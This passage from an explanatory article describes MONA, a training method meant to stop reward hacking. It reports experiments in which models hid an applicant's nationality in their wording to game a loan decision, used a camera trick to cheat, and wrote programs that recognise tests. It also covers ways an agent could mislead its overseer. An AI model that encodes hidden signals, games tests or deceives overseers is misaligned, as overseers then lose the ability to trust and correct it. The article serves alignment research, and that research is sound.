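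In the other, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model's score didn't change, and it was about as high as possible without using nationality.

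These two comparisons are clean because both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward affected the training of the first step.

### Moving the forecast to the overseer

MONA can also use a training horizon of M steps, where M is between one and the length of the whole task. The training objective is then the sum of the immediate rewards over those M steps plus the overseer's approval at the end. This has the same form as the planning formula, with approval as the terminal value. If the approval equals the value of an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, for the same reason that rollout does at least as well as its base policy.

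One objection to MONA is that it still depends on a long-range forecast, which the overseer now has to make. If the overseer misjudges which actions are useful, the agent learns the wrong ones. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval and found that the agent needed a longer training horizon to do the task well, which also made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

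An agent with a shorter horizon can do better than one with a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent trained with a one-step horizon earns 91 and an agent trained with a two-step horizon earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

Relying on the overseer also limits what the agent can achieve. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss so that the agent also doesn't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand. In 2025 they thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of the time and advised against using MONA on them.

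A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily help the overseer. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The hidden signals came back because the simulation correctly showed that they led to higher rewards. A prediction market could fail in the same way if its traders noticed the signals and bet on a high reward. The overseer therefore has to judge whether the action is a sensible way to do the job, not just predict how it will score.

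The method also leaves some ways to cheat. On the second step of the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, which takes only one step. The agent can also gain by misleading the overseer about its present action. If an agent plans explicitly and adds up environment rewards ten steps ahead when it acts, it can find the camera trick however short its training horizon was. To prevent this, its planner would have to use the same short horizon and the same approval as its training.

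Heath began to test imperfect overseers by replacing the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities of the intended behaviour and of cheating, and the approval was the first minus the second. His best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. It had trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents trained for about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task is unlikely to discover the camera trick, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.
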